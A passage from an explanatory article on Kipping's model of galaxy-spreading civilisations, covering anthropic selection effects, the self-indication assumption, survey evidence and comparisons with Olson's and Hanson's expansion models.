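### Observers in the gaps

Treating the Milky Way as a random galaxy is questionable too. Observers like us can't arise in an infected galaxy, so we would find ourselves in an uninfected one whether infections had filled 1% of the universe or 99.9%. This is the selection effect behind Carter's argument about the origin of life. Kipping accepts that someone who reasons this way learns almost nothing about f if our existence is the only evidence.

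The self-indication assumption, which favours possibilities with more observers, gives a different answer. Kipping supposes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to λ. A higher λ then produces more of them but leaves less uninfected space for them to live in. The number of observers is proportional to

λ × e^(−kλ)

where k depends on the speed and the time available. This is largest when kλ = 1, which makes f about 63%. On this reasoning we should expect infections to have filled more than half the universe already. Kipping presents it as a rough argument, and it relies on a disputed rule and on a guess about how civilisations like ours relate to those that spread.

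Looking at other galaxies provides evidence that does not depend on our having survived. If an infection spread at a tenth of the speed of light, light from an infected galaxy would reach us long before the infection did. If half of all galaxies were infected and infection visibly changed them, surveys should have found many altered ones. Kipping's model makes no assumption about what an infected galaxy looks like, so a survey that finds none is evidence against infections only to the extent that they would be visible. It is also much weaker evidence against infections that spread at nearly the speed of light, because they would arrive soon after the first light that showed them.

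Two earlier models include some of these complications. The physicist S. Jay Olson published one of them in 2015. Its formula for the filled share of space is essentially the same as Kipping's, but Olson let the rate of new starts change over time, allowed for a delay before a region is fully taken over, and had civilisations convert some of their matter into radiation, which affects the expansion of the universe. Kipping left these out so that critics would have fewer assumptions to attack, but he added the chance that a galaxy starts an infection of its own, which has no counterpart in a model of continuous space.

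Robin Hanson and colleagues published the other in 2021. They distinguish "loud" aliens from "quiet" ones. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) describes loud aliens as those that expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Quiet aliens lack at least one of these traits. In the model, the rate at which loud civilisations appear rises steeply with time, because each must first complete about six hard steps. Most civilisations should then appear long after ours, unless loud ones will soon have taken all the space. Hanson and colleagues therefore treat our early date as evidence that loud civilisations exist, and estimate that they already control 40% to 50% of the universe. They suppose that we don't see these civilisations because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light.

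Kipping's model does not depend on a theory of evolution, so the recent criticism of hard steps by Mills and colleagues does not affect it. But it cannot estimate λ, only calculate what would follow from each value. Hanson and colleagues do produce an estimate, but they have to assume hard steps and treat our early date as something that needs explaining. Neither model gives a direct limit on quiet civilisations, the target of most radio searches.
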